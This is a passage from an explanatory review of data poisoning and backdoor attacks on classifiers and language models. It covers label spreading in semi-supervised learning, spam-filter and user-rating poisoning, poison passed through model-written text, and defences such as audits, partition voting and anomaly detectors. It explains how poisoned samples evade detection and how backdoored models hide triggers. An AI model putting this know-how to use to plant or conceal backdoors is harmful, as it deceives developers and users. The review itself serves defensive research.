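| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5B: 8; 1.5B: 29; 3B: 16; 7B: 31; 14B: 78; 32B: 54 |
| Yi 1.5 | 6B: 2; 9B: 1 |

Larger models generally need fewer examples to learn anything, which probably explains why they often learn from poisoned samples faster. Bowen and colleagues also consider that safety training may be easier to undo in larger models, but this would explain only harmful behaviour. Neither explanation accounts for Llama 2 or Gemma 2.

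Results also conflict on whether larger models keep more of the poisoned behaviour. According to Bowen and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues found that safety training removed less of the backdoor from larger models. But in Graf and colleagues' experiments, brand preferences faded more in larger models.

Souly and colleagues expect larger models to be increasingly susceptible because the number of poisoned samples an attack needs stays constant while training sets grow, so the attacker has to poison a smaller share of the data. This argument doesn't require larger models to learn poison more easily.

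## What happens when a model's own predictions become training labels?

Labelling data by hand is expensive, so many developers let a model label part of its own training data. An attacker who can add only unlabelled samples may still get a wrong label into that data, because the model supplies the label.

### A threshold for self-made labels

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a small labelled dataset and a much larger unlabelled one. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, introduced a simple method of this kind for images, which repeats four steps:

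1. The model predicts a label for a slightly altered copy of an unlabelled image, for example one shifted by a few pixels.
2. If the model's confidence is at least 0.95, the method accepts the label. Otherwise it ignores the image for now.
3. The model trains on a heavily distorted copy of the image with the accepted label, alongside the labelled images.
4. The model predicts again with its new weights, and images that failed earlier may now pass.

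If ŷ is the accepted label, the loss on an unlabelled image is:

loss = −ln p(ŷ | distorted copy) if confidence ≥ 0.95, and 0 otherwise

Training treats an accepted label as certain, so a prediction made with 95% confidence counts as much as a human reviewer's label. A label to which the model already assigns 95% probability would normally change the weights very little. Distorting the input makes the model less sure of the label, so the weights change more.

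Few images pass the confidence threshold early in training, but more pass as the model becomes more confident. With labels for only 250 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the method reached 94.9% accuracy. Much lower thresholds reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 percentage points, while thresholds of 0.97 and 0.99 did little harm, so the accuracy of the accepted labels mattered more than their number.

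Developers of security classifiers also use confidence thresholds to decide which predictions become training labels. *SemiScope* (2026) searches for the best threshold between 0.5 and 0.99 and warns that low-confidence labels can corrupt the classifier. The damage grows if the developer then generates artificial samples around the mislabelled ones.

But the confidence threshold only tests whether a label agrees with what the model has learned so far. *C-Score* (2026) points out that confidence can stop being a reliable guide to label quality when the unlabelled data comes from a different source than the labelled data. Mistakes at the start also matter. When Sohn and colleagues gave the model one labelled image per class, its median accuracy was 78% with very typical images, but it did no better than guessing with untypical ones.

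### Four rounds of an invented example

This example uses invented numbers and a much simpler rule than real training. A message filter accepts its own label, "benign" or "malicious", when its confidence is at least 95%. An attacker sends it four unlabelled messages. Message A closely resembles mail that reviewers have labelled benign, D is a copy of the fraud the attacker wants to get through, and B and C are steps between them.

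When the filter accepts "benign" as a message's label, retraining adds 3 to the log-odds of "benign" for the messages next to it in the chain, and 2 for those two steps away. Accepting "malicious" subtracts the same amounts. The log-odds start at 3.2 for A, 0.4 for B, −1.0 for C and −1.6 for D. The table shows the filter's confidence in "benign".

| Message | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
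|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 96% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| B | 60% | 97% | 97% | 99.8% |
| C | 27% | 73% | 98% | 98% |
| D | 17% | 17% | 60% | 97% |

In the first round, the filter is only 60% confident that B is harmless, so it rejects that label. Accepting A raises this confidence to 97% in the second round, and accepting B then raises C above the threshold. The filter is initially 83% confident that D is malicious, which is correct but not confident enough for it to accept that label. By the third round it is 60% confident that D is harmless, which is still too low, but D passes in the fourth. Without B and C, its confidence that D is harmless would have stayed at 17%. Unlike in ordinary label flipping, nobody gave any of these messages a wrong label.

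Now suppose that a reviewer has labelled a similar fraudulent message "malicious", which lowers the log-odds of C and D by 1.2 each. A and B still pass, but the other two do not:

| Message | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10% | 45% | 94% | 94% |
| D | 6% | 6% | 31% | 31% |

C stops just below the threshold, so it never affects D, and the filter still classifies D as malicious. If the reviewer's message were a little more similar and lowered the log-odds by 1.4, the filter would accept "malicious" for D in the first round, and that label would spread back to C in the second. The loop spreads correct and wrong labels in the same way, and here a 0.2 difference in log-odds determines whether the correct one spreads.

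### A wrong label that travels from image to image

In *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, Carlini (2021) showed that this kind of attack works on real image classifiers. The attacker chooses a target image and a wrong label for it, then adds a series of unlabelled images that change gradually from a correctly labelled training image into the target.

Carlini recorded the model's predictions throughout one FixMatch run. At first, the model gave the attacker's label a probability of about 10% on every image in the series, as expected with ten classes. After ten epochs (fixed stretches of training), it recognised the first image. It then assigned the attacker's label to one image after another along the series, reaching the target around epoch 80.

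The table shows how many attacks succeeded against FixMatch and two similar methods, MixMatch and UDA. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 contains 1,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled photographs. Carlini did not test UDA on STL-10.

| Poison share of unlabelled data | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 17 of 24 | 16 of 24 | 10 of 16 |
| 0.2% | 21 of 24 | 17 of 24 | 14 of 16 |
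| 0.5% | 24 of 24 | 19 of 24 | 15 of 16 |

For CIFAR-10, 0.1% is about 50 images. According to Carlini, attacks that use correctly labelled poison against ordinary supervised training need about 1% to achieve the same goal. The poisoned models were as accurate as clean ones on other images.

The attack's success depended heavily on the images and labels. In 1,600 further runs with less data and shorter training, 51% of attacks succeeded. Attacks aimed at some labels, such as "bird", succeeded 85% of the time, but those aimed at "horse" succeeded only 25% of the time. Carlini could not explain why some images were easier to attack than others.

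Some attacks stalled, as message C did in the variant above. When the series had too few images near the target, the label usually spread about 90% of the way and stopped. The model's labels no longer changed late in training, so a label that had not reached the target by then never did.

These attackers knew at least one labelled training image. When Carlini tried the attack without this knowledge, the target usually got a label that belonged to neither end of the series. An image in the middle had by chance passed the threshold with a third label, which then spread in both directions. At a poison share of 1%, an improved version gave the target the intended label in 24 of 48 attempts and some wrong label in the other 24.

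### Why better methods were easier to poison

The more accurate a semi-supervised method was, the more often the attack succeeded. On CIFAR-10 with a poison share of 0.2%, the attack worked more than 80% of the time against the three recent methods, but rarely against four older ones whose accuracy was at most about 60%. When Carlini made the recent methods less accurate by using a smaller model and less training, they became harder to poison.

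Carlini suggests that better semi-supervised methods extract more information from unlabelled data, including the attacker's. The attack works because these methods spread labels between similar images, which is also what makes them accurate. Carlini developed the attack mainly on recent methods, which might have exaggerated how much more vulnerable they are than older ones, but he considers this unlikely because the attack is so simple.

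In these tests, improving accuracy with more labelled data reduced successful attacks on some methods, but not reliably. When the number of labelled CIFAR-10 images rose from 40 to 4,000, successful attacks on MixMatch and UDA together fell from 10 of 16 to 3 of 16, while those on FixMatch stayed at 7 of 8. These rates are rough estimates because they come from only eight attempts per method at each label count.

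Carlini's main defence detects poisoned images from the way the label spreads. Many other images influence the model's prediction for a normal unlabelled image, whereas the images in the attacker's series mostly influence one another. The defence records every prediction after each epoch and looks for images whose predictions change in the same way as a few others' did one epoch earlier. For each image, it averages the difference between that image's changes and the earlier changes of its five closest matches. In a typical run, this average was about 0.02 for clean images and below 0.0002 for every poisoned one.

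The defence separated poisoned from clean images perfectly in every task where the attack had worked. Where the attack had failed, the defence still found all the poisoned images but also flagged 0.1% of the clean ones. The clean images that came closest to being flagged were near-duplicates, which also influence one another strongly. The developer has to train twice, once to find the poisoned images and once without them. Carlini expects future attacks to defeat the defence.

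### Backdoors in unlabelled data

When a model's own predictions become training labels, a backdoor attacker needs the model to give the triggered samples the attacker's label. *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (2022) tested existing backdoor attacks with 100 poisoned samples in CIFAR-10, or 0.2% of the training data. One attack failed because the model did not give its poisoned images the intended label. The paper concludes that the poisoned images should come from the attacker's chosen class, so that the model labels them correctly and learns the trigger along with the class. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) likewise treats the model's likely labels as central to whether an attack succeeds.

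These backdoors can be harder to detect than those in labelled data. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) reports that several familiar signs of a backdoor disappear in semi-supervised models, including the difference in loss between clean and poisoned samples. Defences that need many reliable labels are also impractical because the developer has few.

### Mail filters that retrain on what they receive

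Mail filters also learn from data that outsiders supply. Nelson and colleagues assumed in 2008 that an organisation retrained SpamBayes regularly, for example weekly, on all the mail its members received. Retraining only on the filter's mistakes might not keep an attacker's messages out of the training data, because the attacker could design messages that the filter misclassifies.

One version of the 1% attack described earlier made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. A second attack was meant to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sent spam containing words that would probably appear in the bid. With 300 attack messages added to 5,000 others, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words changed the classification of 60% of the targeted messages.

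Nelson and colleagues tried choosing new confidence thresholds after each retraining. The filter stopped classifying legitimate mail as spam, but it marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when the attacker sent only 1% of the mail. They also tested each new message's effect on a small filter before training on it. This caught every message of the first attack without rejecting ordinary spam, but it failed against the second, whose harm appeared only when the targeted message arrived.

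User reports create another loop. If "not spam" reports make a filter let more of a spammer's mail through, the spammer's own accounts receive more messages to report. In 2010, according to Virus Bulletin, Microsoft sued a spammer and several of his companies, alleging that they had used fake Hotmail accounts to mark their messages as "not spam". An associate defended the messages by pointing out that many users had moved them out of their junk folders.

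In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) described the same tactic on a larger scale, with bots voting from compromised accounts. They studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider. The false votes made the filter treat spam as legitimate, which let spammers keep using the same sending addresses for longer. Ramachandran and colleagues found that existing detection methods missed such accounts and developed a method that grouped accounts by behaviour.

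Bursztein's account of the attempts on Gmail's filter is the clearest from an operator, but he does not say whether any of them shifted the decision boundary. The security company Kaspersky writes on Securelist that poisoning is far more dangerous to its own mail filter's model than messages designed to evade it. Outsiders cannot query the model directly, because it is one part of a larger system, but they can influence its training data.

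### Upvotes on a chatbot's own answers

Chatbot developers also train models on users' ratings of the models' answers. A user cannot write the model's answer but can choose the question and the rating. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, simulated a user who prompts a model to sometimes give a false answer and upvotes only that answer. This works only if the model's answer varies, because the user cannot upvote a false answer that the model never gives, and the model learns little from upvotes on one it always gives.

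The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 ratings, 10% of them poisoned. In multiple-choice tests, it chose a false claim about a made-up animal 65% of the time, up from 5%. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. With only 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, it was still 73%. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned ratings matters more than their share, and suggest that ordinary ratings rarely contradict the false claim.

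The false claims mostly disappeared when the model had to answer in its own words. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were poisoned, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended answers with just 200 poisoned ratings, perhaps because the model could already write it. DPO, another common training method, produced much smaller effects, 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open-ended answers, although the paper calls them comparable. The experiments used simulated ratings and no live chatbot, so they don't show how much poisoning a commercial developer's safeguards would stop.

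### Training on text that another model wrote

Developers increasingly train language models on text from other models. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this passes poison from one model to the next. With ordinary attacks, it almost never did. The poisoned models behaved as the attacker wanted when a question triggered that behaviour, but such questions made up at most 0.24% of the datasets from which a developer might take prompts. Adding more poisoned samples would therefore not help an attacker who cannot choose the prompts.

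Liang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks by placing the poison inside answers to unrelated questions. The table compares the two designs for one kind of backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with a poison share of 2%. Each cell gives the result for the ordinary attack first and the redesigned one second.

| Backdoor behaviour | Attack success in the poisoned model | Share of its written samples containing poison |
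|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 86% / 90% | 0.05% / 65% |
| Negative answers | 99.5% / 57% | 0.15% / 53% |
| Refusing requests | 100% / 58% | 0.02% / 57% |

The poisoned model put the poison in more than half of its answers, compared with about 2% if it had matched its training data. The poisoned share therefore grew from one generation of training data to the next. According to the paper, models trained on those answers showed the attacker's behaviour about as often as the original poisoned model did.

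The redesign weakened two of the three backdoors in the first model. Small changes in design mattered a great deal. In another attack, which made a model praise a politician, the share of written samples with poison ranged from 1% to 86%. Text inserted into unrelated answers can also stand out. A check for sudden changes in predictability caught 87% of poisoned samples when the text was placed at random, but only about 30% when the attacker had blended it in. It also wrongly flagged 14% of clean samples.

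Model-written text can pass on a preference without stating it. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a habit from a teacher model by training on the teacher's apparently unrelated output, such as lists of numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes this as a transfer between models that start out identical, and notes that people cannot see the relevant patterns in the data. Checking the data for false statements would not catch these samples, because they contain none.

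*Phantom Transfer* (2026) applies the idea to ordinary short answers. Two teacher models, instructed to favour a chosen entity such as a country, wrote the answers. The researchers deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns referring to the entity. They also had another model, which knew how the attack worked, rate each answer three times, and discarded any in which it detected even slight favour. The remaining data looked like training in brevity, but the paper reports that the poison survived the filtering.

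Mixing in text from a different source may work better. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which drawing 25% of the data from a teacher without the habit almost stopped subliminal learning. When they added a trigger and varied the amount of clean data, they found that clean data can instead strengthen the habit. The trigger probably explains the difference, because clean samples of the same task directly contradict the poison when there is no trigger.

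## How can a defender find poisoned samples or limit what they can do?

A developer who has the training data can look for poisoned samples and delete them. A developer who controls the training can change it so that poison has less effect. Someone who has only a finished model, such as one they downloaded, can still test how it reacts to each input. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) similarly groups defences into those that act before, during and after training.

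### Few poisoned documents in a large corpus

Suppose a developer screens 100 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned. The detector catches every poisoned document and flags only 0.1% of the clean ones. It still flags about 100,000 clean documents, so only about one flagged document in 400 is poisoned. A person who spent a minute on each flagged document would need about 1,700 hours. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the detector would have to flag only 0.00025% of the clean ones.

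The developer could also delete every flagged document unread and lose only 0.1% of the corpus, which would be worthwhile with a detector this good. But if the detector caught 90% of the poison, an attacker could plant 2,500 documents and expect 250 to remain. Real detectors also tend to raise far more false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the developer would delete five million clean documents.

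### Outliers in a network's representations

Two well-known detection methods from 2018 use a network trained on the suspect data. The network turns each input into a list of numbers, its representation, before assigning a label. A trigger usually shifts the representations of all poisoned samples in the same direction. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the representations of one class vary most and removes the samples furthest from the average in that direction. Activation clustering divides each class into two groups by representation and treats the smaller group as suspect.

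Both methods rely on the poison forming a visible group within its class. If a share ε of a class lies a distance d from the rest, it adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance in that direction. When ε is small, this exceeds the clean samples' variance s² only if d is larger than about s/√ε. At a poison share of 10%, d has to be just over three times s. For 250 documents among 100 million, it has to be more than 600 times s.

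Spectral signatures and activation clustering also work less well when class sizes are very unequal. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on CIFAR-10 images with a simple patch as the trigger. When the largest class was twice the size of the smallest, each method caught about 56% of the poisoned images. When it was 100 times the size, spectral signatures caught 30% and activation clustering caught 39%.

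### Auditing labels with a network that never learned them

A flipped label leaves nothing unusual in the input, so a defender has to compare the label with the content. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* examines how to do this for FLIP, an attack that plants a backdoor by changing only labels, so no training image carries the trigger. The attacker chooses wrong labels for clean images so that a network trained on them behaves like one trained on ordinary backdoored data. With 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels changed, the network classified 99.7% of truck images with the trigger as deer. In a second attack, the network classified 94.7% of dog images with the trigger as cats.

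A simple audit finds the 20 images most similar to each training image and counts how many have a different label. Similarity depends on the network that supplies the representations, and the choice of network mattered more than the audit's formula. Each audit's score (AUROC) is the chance that it rates a random mislabelled image as more suspicious than a random correctly labelled one. Guessing gives 0.5.

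In the dog attack, the audit scored 0.546 with representations from the poisoned network and 0.967 with those from DINOv2, a public image network that was not trained on the dataset's labels. A network of the same design as the poisoned one, trained on the correct labels, gave 0.995, but a defender who had those labels would not need an audit. The poisoned network does badly because it has learned the wrong labels. Learning to classify a dog confidently as a cat moves the dog's representation towards those of the cats, so its nearest neighbours are also labelled "cat".

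A second audit compares each image with the average representation of every class and flags it if it is closer to another class's average than to that of its labelled class. The table shows how many clean images each method would delete to catch 90% of the flipped labels. SPECTRE refines the spectral signatures method to reduce distortion from outliers. The first three methods use the poisoned network, and the last uses DINOv2.

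| Method | Clean images lost, truck attack | Clean images lost, dog attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 11,145 | did not reach 90% |
| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| SPECTRE | 8,555 | did not reach 90% |
| Class-average audit | 69 | 2,082 |

Deleting 2,981 images flagged by the class-average audit and retraining the network on the rest reduced the truck attack's success rate to 0.2% and raised clean accuracy from 89.5% to 92.2%. In the dog attack, deleting 2,728 images left a success rate of 24.3%, compared with 6.1% for a clean network.

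An attacker who knows the audit can choose flips that it will miss. In a simulation of this for the dog attack, the class-average audit found only 1.4% of the flips, while counting neighbours found 58.5% of the same flips. But restricting the choice of flips makes the attack less effective. The reported results imply that these restricted attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time even with no defence. Finding more of the flips did not always help. One audit caught 45% of them and another 28%, but the retrained networks differed by only about two percentage points, which could be chance.

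The audit may work less well on other kinds of data. DINOv2 learned from web images much like those in CIFAR-10, and nobody has shown that it would group medical scans or satellite images as usefully. Using a separate network also doesn't help every method. In the dog attack, activation clustering's score fell from 0.903 to 0.122 when the researchers applied it to DINOv2's representations. That method ignores labels and depends on structure that the poisoned network creates when it learns the backdoor.

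### RPP and the size of the trigger

Lin and colleagues also propose Randomized Probability Perturbation (RPP), a detector for images that carry a trigger. The developer first trains a network briefly on the suspect data, so that it learns any backdoor. The detector then adds random noise to each image several times and measures how much the network's probabilities change. A strong trigger tends to hold the prediction steady, so the detector flags images whose probabilities change unusually little. It sets the threshold using images known to be clean (100 in the main experiments).

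A theorem in the paper states that the detector will catch a poisoned image if the trigger is large enough:

trigger size ≥ σ · (Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q))

The trigger's size is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, and σ is the strength of the noise. p is the network's confidence in the attacker's label when the trigger is present, and q is an upper limit on how often the noisy image gets that label without the trigger. In practice, ζ is the detection threshold, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1, p = 0.99, ζ = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the trigger would need a size of at least 1.26. This minimum varies with the network and the image. The experiments on the theorem used triggers with a size of 0.8 or more.

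The theorem's guarantee looks weaker than stated, because the derivation sets a lower limit on how much noise changes the prediction for a poisoned image, while certain detection would need an upper limit. A large trigger that stopped working under noise could meet the size condition and still escape detection. With triggers of size 0.8 or more, the detector caught between 84.5% and 100% of poisoned images across four datasets and various class sizes.

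False alarms were also more common than the theory predicts. With 100 calibration images and a target rate of 5%, the paper's bound is about 6%, but the measured rates ranged from 1.2% to 31.2%. This may be because the network had trained on the inspected images but not on the calibration images, so its predictions for the inspected images were steadier.

An attacker can use a smaller trigger and compensate by poisoning more samples. When Lin and colleagues tried this with triggers below 0.8 and a poison share of 10%, the detector still caught 99.7% of poisoned images if all classes were equally large, but only 46.5% if the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest.

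### Splitting the data and taking a vote

A developer who controls training can limit the damage from poisoned samples without finding them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into k groups, trains a separate model on each and lets the models vote. A fixed formula assigns each sample to a group from that sample's content alone, so an added sample cannot move others between groups. Adding or removing a sample therefore affects only one model and changes at most one vote.

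Suppose 250 models vote on a message, with 180 votes for one label, 40 for the runner-up and 30 for other labels. An attacker gains most by turning votes for the winner into votes for the runner-up, since each such change narrows the gap by two. After 69 changes the result is 111 to 109, and after 70 it is a tie at 110. The guaranteed number of harmless changes is:

r = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2, rounded down

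Here t is 1 if a tie goes to the runner-up and 0 if it goes to the winner, so r is 69 or 70. Altering an existing sample counts as two changes, because it removes one sample and adds another, possibly in a different group. The vote therefore withstands only 34 or 35 altered samples.

The guarantee holds for backdoors as well as flipped labels. It means that the vote on this input would have been the same without the poison. The answer can still be wrong, because even clean models may misclassify a message with a trigger in it.

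The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from so little data. With 250 groups, each CIFAR-10 model has about 200 images. Levine and Feizi also built a version that protects only against flipped labels. It assumes the images are trustworthy, so all models can share features learned from the whole unlabelled dataset. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10. The last column shows how many changes the vote can withstand and still be correct, for at least half of the test images.

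| Protection | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any change to the data | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Any change to the data | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Any change to the data | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |
| Flipped labels only | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| Flipped labels only | 250 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
| Flipped labels only | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

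A vote among more models can tolerate more changed votes, but only if the models agree with one another. In the general version, increasing the number of models from 50 to 250 made them so inaccurate that the guarantee shrank. The label-only version avoids this problem, but its guarantee covers only 392 flipped labels, far fewer than the 1,500 in the FLIP attack.

The guarantee is harder to get for language models. Guaranteeing an answer against 250 added documents would take at least 500 models that all gave the same answer, each trained on 0.2% of the text. But the guarantee assumes that a single poisoned sample can change a model's vote, whereas the gibberish backdoor failed in every model trained with 100 poisoned documents. If an attacker's 250 documents were spread evenly over ten models, each would train on only 25 of them, and the vote would probably hold even though the guarantee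 for ten models covers at most five poisoned documents. An attacker who knew the assignment formula could concentrate the poison in a few groups, but would still have to change the votes of several models.

### Improvements to the vote

Training many models takes less compute than it first seemed. In the original experiments, training on one processor took about 75 minutes for 50 CIFAR-10 models and 145 minutes for 250. Wang and Feizi (2023) point out in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that a model trained on less data can also be smaller. On 1.28 million small ImageNet photographs, 16 narrow networks took 2.9 hours to train, compared with 5.3 hours for one wide network. But every prediction needs all 16 networks, so classifying 50,000 images took 78 seconds, compared with 14 for the wide network.

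*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by letting the groups overlap. The method splits the data into smaller parts and gives each part to several models, so each model learns from more than one part. There may be little room to improve further against attackers who can change samples freely. Wang and colleagues show that, if the lethal dose conjecture is true, voting with the most data-efficient learner already tolerates as much poison as any defence could, up to a constant factor.

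In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) improve the guarantee against flipped labels by calculating how many flips each model needs before it changes its vote, instead of assuming that one is enough. They then find the fewest flips an attacker needs to change the overall result. Suppose ten models vote eight to two and each of the eight would need 50 flips. The attacker has to change at least three votes, which takes at least 150 flips, while the older guarantee covers only two or three flips.

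On CIFAR-10, ten models using this method withstood up to 26.5% more flips for the median test image than 1,000 models using the older one. This weakens the case for training hundreds of models. The calculation is exact only for idealised, infinitely wide networks, so the researchers used a looser method for ordinary ones.

*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends voting beyond images to graphs, whose points are linked and therefore not independent. The guarantee still holds as long as each item's group does not depend on the value of any other item.

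*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) has 20 language models vote on every token. It tests the vote against the attack from PoisonBench, which makes a model mention a chosen name. With 10% of the preference data manipulated, a single model with about a billion parameters mentioned one politician in 35.7% of cases, and the vote reduced this to 1.5%. No certificate of this kind covers that much poison, so the vote did much better here than its guarantee. Each model's training data was presumably still about 10% poisoned, but contained only about a twentieth of the poisoned samples. This fits the evidence that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the data.

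All these methods assume that the poisoned samples are few compared with the dataset, as *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes. An attacker who can put enough poisoned samples into most of the groups controls the result of the vote.

### A branch that absorbs the backdoor

Networks often learn a trigger sooner than the real task because the trigger is simpler. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to confine the backdoor to a part of the network that the developer later removes.

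One defence adds a shallower branch beside the main network. The branch has two or three layers for the two image networks in the main experiments, and half as many blocks as the main network for vision transformers. Both branches learn normally during the first pass through the data, and the shallow one learns the trigger faster. After that, extra terms in the loss push the branches towards different representations and different predictions. These terms also reinforce what the shallow branch has already learned and discourage the main network from learning the same thing.

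The combined prediction gives less weight to whichever branch is more certain, so the main network can still learn the easy clean samples that the shallow branch learned first. After training, the developer deletes the shallow branch. The method needs no clean samples and no knowledge of the trigger.

With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and no defence, ten attacks succeeded 93% of the time on average. The method cut their success rates to about 1% or less and lowered average clean accuracy from 89.8% to 89.4%. It increased training time from 1,052 to 1,332 seconds, while the other defences compared took between 2,159 and 13,691 seconds.

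The method depends on all four of its extra loss terms. When the researchers left out any one of them, two attacks with more complex triggers succeeded at least 65% of the time. One of these triggers slightly warps the whole image, and the other differs from image to image. *BackdoorBench* found that networks do not always learn poison faster than clean data, so the shallow branch may sometimes be too slow. It would probably also miss ordinary flipped labels, because they share no simple feature for it to learn.

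Zhu and colleagues tried three attacks designed to defeat the method. The most successful used triggers that made poisoned images resemble clean ones inside the network, and the defence reduced its success rate from 80.8% to 1.9%. These attackers had to tune their triggers on their own network, and the tuning carried over poorly to the defender's newly trained network. The study does not cover attackers who control the training.

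### Checking a finished model

Someone who downloads a model usually cannot inspect its training data. ConfGuard, described earlier, stops answers that contain long runs of near-certain tokens, and the ToxScreen experiments tried to recover the trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) instead tests whether the model handles a new input the same way it handles inputs the defender trusts.

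To test a new input, the detector makes many small changes to the model's weights. After each change, it records the loss on that input, using the model's own answer as the label, and the loss on each trusted sample. If two inputs depend on the same weights, their losses tend to rise and fall together. The detector flags the new input if its loss correlates too weakly with those of the trusted samples.

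In the message filter, small changes to the trigger's weight alter the loss only on messages that contain the trigger, which can expose the backdoor. This separation is less complete in a deep network, where a backdoor shares weights with other abilities. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor must still rely mostly on changes that barely affect normal behaviour, since otherwise accuracy on clean inputs would fall and reveal it.

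They compared their detector with seven other defences, using this rating:

rating = (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and one that stops an always-successful attack with no downside scores 1. With 5% of the data poisoned, the best version of the proposed defence for checking inputs one at a time averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and image dataset, compared with 0.83 for the next best defence. With 0.1% poisoned, it averaged only 0.63, compared with 0.59 for its strongest competitor.

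Part of this drop may come from how the rating is calculated. If an attack succeeds only 30% of the time without a defence, even a perfect defence cannot score above 0.65, and attacks with little poison are often weak. Each test also used the detection threshold that gave the best rating, whereas a real defender would have to set the threshold without knowing which inputs were attacks.

The detector did very well on language models. In one test, the trigger was a user biography describing a software engineer. The detector's AUROC was 0.98, while the best of four methods that examine internal representations reached 0.76. It also separated all triggered inputs from clean ones in a model trained to hide its backdoor from such methods. However, that model had not been trained to evade this detector, and an attack designed to evade it might do better. The backdoors in these tests also produced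 one fixed sentence, which may be easier to detect than varied behaviour such as writing insecure code.

The method needs much more computation than checking internal representations, which usually takes a single pass through the model. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it as a second stage for inputs flagged by a detector that needs less computation. The method also needs trusted samples, though it still worked reasonably well when up to 5% of these contained the same trigger.

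### Source limits, duplicate removal and trusted samples

Developers can also take the simpler step of limiting how many documents each source may contribute, which does not require recognising poison. If a developer accepts at most ten documents from any website, an attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents has to control at least 25 websites. The limit has to be a fixed number rather than a percentage of the corpus, because even 0.01% of a corpus of 100 million documents is 10,000 documents.

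How well a limit on samples per source works depends on how the developer defines a source. An attacker can buy many expired domains cheaply, or post poisoned comments on hundreds of sites without owning any of them. For the smaller datasets used in fine-tuning, a limit per contributor is more practical, provided contributors cannot easily open several accounts. Developers often collect this data from crowd workers or open-source communities, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such data is difficult to vet.

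Removing duplicates stops only attackers who don't reword their poisoned samples. If all 250 poisoned messages in the worked example were identical, removing duplicates would cut the filter's confidence in the label "benign" from 97% to 4.5%.

Removing duplicates can help an attacker who flips labels. Suppose a fraud filter's training data contain 1,000 correctly labelled fraudulent messages and 250 similar ones that an attacker has labelled "benign", so the filter's confidence in "benign" is 20%. If the 1,000 messages are copies of 100 different texts, while the attacker's are all different, removing duplicates leaves 100 correctly labelled messages and 250 mislabelled ones, and confidence in "benign" rises to 71%. A developer can reduce this risk by checking whether near-identical inputs have conflicting labels before deleting any of them.

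Trusted clean samples help most against flipped labels, because they directly contradict the poisoned labels. Adding 1,000 trusted fraudulent messages to the original 1,000 would lower confidence in the wrong label from 20% to 11%. Trusted samples also let a defender measure accuracy on the small groups of inputs that targeted flips harm.

Adding clean samples does little by itself against a backdoor, since they rarely contain the trigger. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that further training on clean data completely removed one backdoor triggered by news headlines from the future, but other backdoors survived. A small set of trusted samples is more useful as the reference for a detector, such as RPP or the attribution method, than as extra training data. If the detector catches enough triggered inputs for the developer to work out the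 trigger, the developer can write samples that pair the trigger with the correct label. These weaken a backdoor far faster than ordinary clean samples.
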